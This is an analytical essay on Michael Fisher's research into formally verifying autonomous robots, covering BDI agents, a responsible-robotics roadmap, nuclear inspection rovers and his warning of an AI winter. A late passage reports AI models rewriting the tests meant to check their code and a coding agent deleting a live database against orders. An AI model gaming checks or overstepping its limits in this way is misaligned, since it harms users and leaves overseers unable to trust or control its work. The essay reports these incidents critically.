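In the notation of Fisher's group, the agent would have two plans:

sensor_lost : B can_return ← retrace path, land at the entrance, report the fault

sensor_lost : ¬B can_return ← descend slowly, land, report the fault

An engineer could then use a model checker to try to prove

□(B sensor_lost ⇒ ◇B landed)

which means that whenever the agent believes it has lost the sensor, it eventually believes it has landed. This would catch a missing plan, but two dangers would remain. The symbol ◇ sets no deadline, whereas the battery does. And if the sensor has frozen and keeps repeating its last reading, the agent may never come to believe that anything is wrong. A runtime monitor might notice by comparing the frozen reading with the drone's movement.

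Knowing when a part has failed can matter more than how often it fails, as Araiza-Illan and colleagues show with two hypothetical systems for working out a vehicle's position. The first is right 99% of the time but never detects its errors, so it gives the vehicle a wrong position without warning 1% of the time. The second is right only 90% of the time but detects 99% of its failures, so it does this just 0.1% of the time (10% × 1%). They complain that the first system would be much easier to publish in a leading venue. However, the second system reports a failure 9.9% of the time, and the vehicle needs a safe way to respond each time.

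Fail-safe design can also conflict with sustainability. A spare sensor would make the drone safer, but somebody has to manufacture it and the drone has to carry it on every flight. The plan for the BSI guide covers this problem under the resource implications of redundancy.

### The 2025 roadmap

By this time Fisher was applying "responsible" to technology in general. He lists among his recent work a 2024 piece for BCS, the British Computer Society, called "Responsible Development of Technology". The fullest statement of this wider view is the roadmap, which came out of a September 2023 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. Its 31 authors include roboticists, computer scientists and philosophers, and Fisher is the corresponding author. They credit his chair with supporting his work on the roadmap, and the Computational Agent Responsibility project with some of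 the funding.

They define responsible robotics as the idea that everyone involved in developing, deploying, integrating, using and maintaining robots needs to act responsibly towards all stakeholders, including society, animals and the natural environment. This responsibility belongs to people and includes moral, legal, social and environmental duties, and those of a particular role or profession. They leave some questions open, including whether a robot could itself bear responsibility.

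This differs greatly from the Academy's 2019 aim of proving that a robot always makes the safest and most ethical decisions. In one of the roadmap's examples, a robot vacuum cleaner filmed a person in the bathroom, and people at the robot company spread the footage on social media. Leaving out the camera or restricting access to the recordings more tightly might have protected that person, but a proof that the cleaner always chose the right action would not have.

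The authors want robotics to respect dignity, autonomy, privacy and safety, and to promote trust, fairness, accountability and sustainability. People also need to be able to find out what a robot does, understand why and anticipate what it will do next. The authors do not rank these values and admit that some conflict. For example, tracking warehouse workers can make the robots around them safer, but the workers may not want their managers to see the data. Predictability also has drawbacks, since a fully predictable robot in a public place is easier to abuse.

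The roadmap recommends steps for several groups. Universities should teach engineers about ethics and misuse, companies should assess risks and be open about their products' limits, and governments should make and enforce rules and keep them up to date. The authors also list twelve urgent gaps, including these:

| Gap | Who should fill it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators of progress in responsible robotics | Social scientists, and standards committees with input from industry | Short term |
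| Working out requirements for responsible robots | Interdisciplinary researchers, software engineers | Short term |
| Teaching responsible robotics | Educators, researchers | Short term |
| Reporting irresponsible incidents and practices | Legislation, regulation, professionalisation | Medium term |
| A second-hand robot market | Insurers, regulators, businesses, roboticists | Medium term |
| Trade-offs between values | Policy experts and regulators, with engineers, social scientists, philosophers and citizens | Long term |

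The roadmap gives no years for "short", "medium" or "long". It acknowledges that it mostly represents wealthy Western research communities and does not cover the law, a serious omission because the roadmap depends on regulators.

Formal verification has a surprisingly small place in the paper. The paper recommends that an independent organisation check a prototype before release, and it describes seven procedures, including inspecting the robot by eye and ear, testing it under normal and abnormal conditions, and reviewing its circuit diagrams, software and risk assessment. None requires formal verification. The paper lists clear specifications and verification tools only among the less immediate gaps, for engineers to address.

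### Voluntary and hard to measure

An obvious objection is that companies don't have to follow BS 8611 or IEEE 7009 unless a law, a regulator or a customer requires it, and that a roadmap isn't binding. Adam and colleagues (2025), writing about farm robots, argue that standards such as IEEE 7009 often target conventional, deterministic systems and may not fully address the autonomy of modern robots. This is odd, because the IEEE wrote that standard specifically for autonomous systems. They also date it to 2022, two years before it was published, so they may be criticising a draft.

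Araiza-Illan and colleagues do not claim that voluntary guidance is enough, and they also propose regulation, independent checks, and simpler, cheaper insurance and liability for "responsibly produced" robots. The insurance and liability proposal seems the most promising, because it would give manufacturers a financial reason to take part even where no law required it. But insurers can only offer the discount if they can tell which robots qualify, and for that they need indicators of progress. These did not yet exist, and Araiza-Illan and colleagues list them first among the urgent gaps.

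Those indicators will be harder to produce for some values than for others. The paper asks whether anyone can measure trust directly. Energy use is easier to measure. *AMT/10*, the BSI robotics committee's list of standards, includes ISO/TS 25213:2026, an international document published in September 2026 with test methods for the energy consumption of robots. It applies to six-axis industrial arms. In 2024 MTA, a British trade association, said its planned scope included the test conditions and how to present the results. A factory could use such tests to compare how much electricity two arms use, but it would need other methods to compare the mining for their materials or the waste they leave.

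## Nuclear robotics and the argument over data-driven AI, 2021 to 2026

Verified robots have a clear use at nuclear sites, where they can enter radioactive stores in place of people. Britain's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority plans to decommission 17 old sites. One of them, Sellafield, accounts for about 85% of the country's nuclear waste, according to *Safe-ROS* (2025), a paper on software for safety-critical robots. Anyone who wants to use an autonomous robot at such a site has to convince the Office for Nuclear Regulation that the robot is acceptably safe.

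### Principles for hazardous places

In June 2021 Matt Luckcuck, Fisher, Dennis and three co-authors published a white paper on how to develop autonomous systems for hazardous places and show that they are safe to use there. Staff from the regulator helped to write it. The white paper came from the RAIN Hub (Robotics and AI in Nuclear), and its seven main recommendations add to existing rules on robots, control systems and safety-critical software. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) quotes its central requirement, that autonomous components "should be as transparent and verifiable as possible".

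In *Can we use autonomous robotic systems in hazardous environments?*, Fisher, Dennis and Luckcuck (2022) explained the recommendations to policymakers through three themes. The first is that developers should look for ethical hazards at the start, along with safety and security hazards. For instance, bias in a component's training data is very hard to remove later.

The second theme, "Your sector isn't special", is that decision-making software raises much the same problems in a reactor as on an offshore wind turbine, although the physical dangers differ. Early physical tests of an autonomous robot can be dangerous, so code analysis and simulation matter more than they do for other software.

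The third is to design for verification. Fisher and colleagues accept that strong mathematical analysis may be impossible for low-level decisions such as classifying an image, but they call it essential for high-level choices about what the robot does. They want regulators to enforce minimum standards of transparency and verification in every sector.

The nuclear industry expects a safety system to be independent of the system it protects, so Farrell and colleagues describe an inspection robot whose safety system runs in parallel with its control software. *Safe-ROS* uses a BDI agent as the safety system for a four-wheeled robot that makes routine inspections. The team checked the agent with AJPF, the model checker from Fisher's earlier work. This arrangement suits formal verification well because the control software can be large and complicated, as long as the agent supervising it is small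 enough to check and can stop the robot in time.

### Verifying a robot one part at a time

Engineers who check each part of a robot by a different method must still combine the results into a statement about the whole. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2022, revised August 2026) proposes a way to do this for robots built on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework in which separate programs, called nodes, send each other messages. Fisher is one of its six authors, who credit the Academy's chair scheme with supporting his work and Rafael Cardoso's.

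Each node gets a contract, which consists of an assumption *A* about its inputs and a guarantee *G* about its outputs:

*A*(input) ⇒ ◇*G*(output)

If the input satisfies the assumption, the node will eventually produce an output that satisfies the guarantee. Now suppose that node 1 feeds node 2. If node 1's guarantee is enough to satisfy node 2's assumption, the contracts combine:

*A*₁ ⇒ ◇*G*₁, *G*₁ ⇒ *A*₂ and *A*₂ ⇒ ◇*G*₂ together give *A*₁ ⇒ ◇*G*₂

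Similar rules cover a node that feeds several others, a node that takes input from several others, and loops. The rule for several inputs assumes that each output remains available until the others arrive.

The team tried this on a simulated rover that visits 12 waypoints in a nuclear waste store, measures the radiation at each, and returns to the entrance if a reading is dangerous. They reduced its software to four parts and chose a different check for each:

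| Part | What it must do | How the team checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Give one estimated position | Reading the code |
| Navigation | Recognise when the rover has arrived | 47 simulated journeys |
| Agent | Decide whether to inspect, move on or leave | Model checking with AJPF |
| Radiation sensor | Label readings below 120 green, from 120 up to 250 orange, and 250 or more red | Proof by hand |

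They used the rule for several inputs to derive that the agent's guarantees will eventually hold if the rover has a single valid position and the radiation reading is not negative.

Writing the requirements was again the tricky part. The agent's "inspect" action does not name a waypoint, so a rover that skipped waypoint 4 but inspected waypoint 5 would still have satisfied the team's first formula. The team noticed this and also checked a version based on which waypoints the agent believed it had inspected.

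They seem to have missed another mistake. One guarantee in the agent's contract is meant to send the rover to the exit when radiation is dangerous or when there is no next waypoint. But the formula covers every waypoint number, not just the rover's current one. Since there is never a waypoint 13, the formula, taken literally, requires the rover to go to the exit at all times. The model-checking results are unaffected because the team wrote those properties separately, but the result for the whole rover relies on the faulty contract.

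The navigation result is also weaker than the paper suggests. The rover stopped 21.4 cm from its goal on average, 8 cm at best and 43 cm at worst. Luckcuck and colleagues conclude that navigation met its contract because they had allowed an error of 25 cm in each of two directions. An error of 25 cm in both directions would put the rover about 35 cm from its goal, so the worst journey exceeded the limit. They also report a standard deviation of 4 mm, which is impossible because the worst journey alone would raise it above 3 cm. They may have meant 4 cm.

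After these checks, a tool called VANDA turns the guarantees into runtime monitors. The team timed the rover with and without monitors, averaging over 30 runs, and found the added delay negligible. The monitors check guarantees but not assumptions, so an alarm does not show whether a program is faulty or its surroundings have broken an assumption.

The approach lets engineers replace a part without starting again. The team designed a second version of the agent in Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for proofs, and verified it against the same contract. They also reviewed 56 earlier papers on verifying autonomous systems and judged that their approach would work for the systems in 20 of them. Another 20 involved swarms or other distributed systems, which the rules cannot yet handle.

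The rules can also miss a property that engineers want. For a different rover, an earlier method started from the requirement that the battery never runs out and proved that the contracts implied it. The new rules work forwards from the contracts and showed only that the rover recharges fully when it needs to. People still apply the rules by hand, which will become harder as robots gain more parts. Fisher lists the compositional work among his recent research, along with "Expedited BDI", a 2025 paper on BDI agents.

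### CRADLE and the 2026 award

Fisher is the academic lead of CRADLE, the Centre for Robotic Autonomy in Demanding and Long-lasting Environments, which runs from September 2023 to August 2028. It is a partnership between the University of Manchester and an engineering company, originally Jacobs and now Amentum. The company and the university share the cost with UK Research and Innovation, according to the Autonomy and Verification Network. The university lists 17 co-investigators, including Dennis and the nuclear roboticist Barry Lennox.

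Amentum has experience building robots for places people cannot safely enter. Its *Robotics Design and Development for Harsh Environments* describes a robotic laser cutter for dismantling equipment, inspection systems for sewers and pipelines, and a submersible that helps the British Army decide where to put pontoon bridges. These are the company's products, so they do not show that CRADLE's research is already in use.

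In 2026 Fisher and Lennox won the Colin Campbell Mitchell Award, a £6,000 team prize for engineering, with Rob Buckingham, Kirsty Hewitson, James Kell and Duncan Steel. They won for "Robotics Technology for Industry Exploitation", a way for researchers and companies to work together so that robots reach industrial sites sooner. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Colin Campbell Mitchell Award* page estimates that the work has saved Sellafield and the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority around £20 million, and projects a future value of £500 million if the technologies are adopted more widely.

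The Academy credits these benefits to the team's work as a whole and does not mention verification. Some of the savings may depend on verification, since an operator can't save money with a robot the regulator won't allow on site, but the award gives no way to estimate how much.

### Fisher's warning of an AI winter

Fisher (2025), in *Insulating Robotics from an AI Winter*, argued that exaggerated promises about AI could end in a collapse of confidence that would also hurt robotics. An AI winter is a period when funding and interest dry up after AI disappoints people, as happened in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s. Fisher feared that in such a winter robotics would lose government support, investment, research money and public goodwill. He also saw a danger if the boom continued, because fashionable terms such as "Physical AI" could displace robotics as a separate field.

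Fisher's technical objection is to data-driven AI, which learns its behaviour from data, as neural networks and language models do. He wrote that any argument that such a system is correct is probabilistic and usually rests on data whose distribution nobody knows. He concluded that engineers cannot rely on these systems for safety-critical decisions in robots, and should leave every critical decision to symbolic AI, which represents knowledge and rules explicitly so that people can inspect and verify its reasoning. BDI agents are a form of symbolic AI.

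Fisher added that much of a robot's software, such as adaptive control and fault diagnosis, need not be AI, and that people could still build useful robots if data-driven AI vanished. The nuclear rover supports his point, since none of its four parts uses a learned model. A robot that sorts mixed waste would be harder to build without learned models, because it has to recognise what it is picking up.

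### When probability is good enough

A probabilistic argument can be strong, and safety engineers already work with failure rates. The strictest level of IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronics, requires a rate below one dangerous failure per 100 million hours of continuous operation. In their 2022 article, Fisher and colleagues asked for hazards to be reduced "as much as is reasonably practicable", which does not require certainty. The rover's navigation passed on the evidence of 47 simulated journeys.

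Fisher's point about unknown data is stronger. A manufacturer can test thousands of relays in conditions close to those in which customers will use them, but a vision system may encounter a corroded drum in poor light, unlike anything in its training or test data. Its test score is then a poor guide to how it will behave. Testing alone also takes far too long at the strictest level. To show with 95% confidence that a robot meets the IEC limit, engineers would need about 300 million hours without a dangerous failure, or 34,000 years for a single robot. For the most dangerous tasks, then, the problem with data-driven AI is that it is hard to show that its probability of failure is low enough.

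Handing the decision to a symbolic agent solves only part of this problem. The survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) notes that an agent's beliefs may be partial or inaccurate. In the design proposed by Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, learned components do narrow jobs such as vision, and a BDI agent decides what to do. If the vision component fails to notice a worker on the floor, the agent may drive on without breaking any of its rules. Recognising the worker is therefore as critical as deciding to stop, and Fisher's rule would forbid leaving it to a neural network, a restriction that few robots working around people could meet.

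The division still has advantages. In that design, an operator could ask why the rover went to waypoint C instead of B and learn that it believed an obstacle was in the way. An inspector could ask why the rover can't go somewhere, and the agent would test the instruction without moving the rover and report which rule prevented it. These answers would make it much easier to tell whether a mistake came from the rules or the sensors.

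Researchers have also begun to apply probability to the agents themselves. In *Quantitative Operational Monitoring*, Farrell, Ferrando and Xu (2025) combine live data with probabilistic verification to measure the effect of a BDI agent's decisions when, for example, its movements are imprecise. This approach seems a better model for robotics than a strict choice between proof and probability.

Fisher lists expert systems among the symbolic methods that could benefit robotics, but their history is another reason for caution. They were expensive to maintain and coped badly with situations their developers had not foreseen. The AI winter of the late 1980s followed the collapse of the market for them. People can inspect explicit rules, but they also have to write and update them.

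### AI progress and investment

Fisher wrote that the practical uses of AI appeared limited to recognising and generating patterns. That description was too narrow even when he wrote it, and AI has advanced since. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures software tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and has found that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles in less than a year. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest.

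AlphaProof also partly supports Fisher's preference for symbolic methods, because it writes its proofs in the language of the proof checker Lean. A learned model finds the proof and a symbolic program checks it, so nobody has to trust the model. A robot could work similarly, with a learned component proposing actions and a verified agent rejecting unsafe ones. But a proof checker has all the information it needs, whereas the robot's agent has to rely on sensors. Models that can write proofs might also take over some of the work that Luckcuck and colleagues still do by hand.

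Fisher also claimed that generative AI hardly improves productivity in general tasks and significantly reduces experts' productivity, but the evidence is more mixed. In a METR trial published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on average when they could use AI tools, but they were working on large projects they already knew well, with the tools of early 2025. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15%, with the largest gains among the least experienced.

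The crash had not come by early December 2026. Large technology companies were still spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and equipment, but that could also happen in a bubble. Revenue is better evidence of demand, and the leading AI companies' sales have grown very quickly, although their computing costs have grown too. Investors could still lose a great deal of money if the companies have built too much. That would differ from the crash Fisher described, in which confidence collapses because AI fails to do what its promoters promised.

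His concern about reliability has held up much better. Researchers have repeatedly caught AI models working around restrictions to finish a task, for example by rewriting the tests meant to check their code. In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database despite orders to change nothing. A robot that behaved like this might be told to stay out of a radioactive area and find another way in. A BDI agent with a fixed set of plans cannot invent such a route, and a model checker can confirm that none of its plans sends it into an area it believes is radioactive. This is a good reason to accept a less capable decision-maker for a robot in a nuclear store.

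### Keeping robotics separate

Fisher mainly recommended that the government state clearly that robotics and data-driven AI are linked but distinct, and avoid merging them in policy. He also wanted a plan for retraining AI specialists and reusing their hardware after a crash, and encouragement for companies to follow a responsible approach like the one in a 2024 government tool for public-sector teams. That approach includes measured language about what a technology can do, in keeping with the 2025 roadmap.

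There is a good case for separate safety rules for robots, because a robot can injure someone and a regulator needs to examine its motors and sensors as well as its software. The case for separate funding is weaker, because robotics has benefited from its association with AI, including in Fisher's own career. The hub behind the 2021 white paper was called Robotics and AI in Nuclear, and the Academy praised the 2026 prizewinners for putting "robotics and AI research" to use. A separate robotics budget might be better protected if AI funding crashed, but it might also be smaller while the AI boom lasts.

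Fisher's 40% secondment to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade lets him put his case directly to officials. It shows that the government wants his advice on robotics, but not that it adopts his recommendations.
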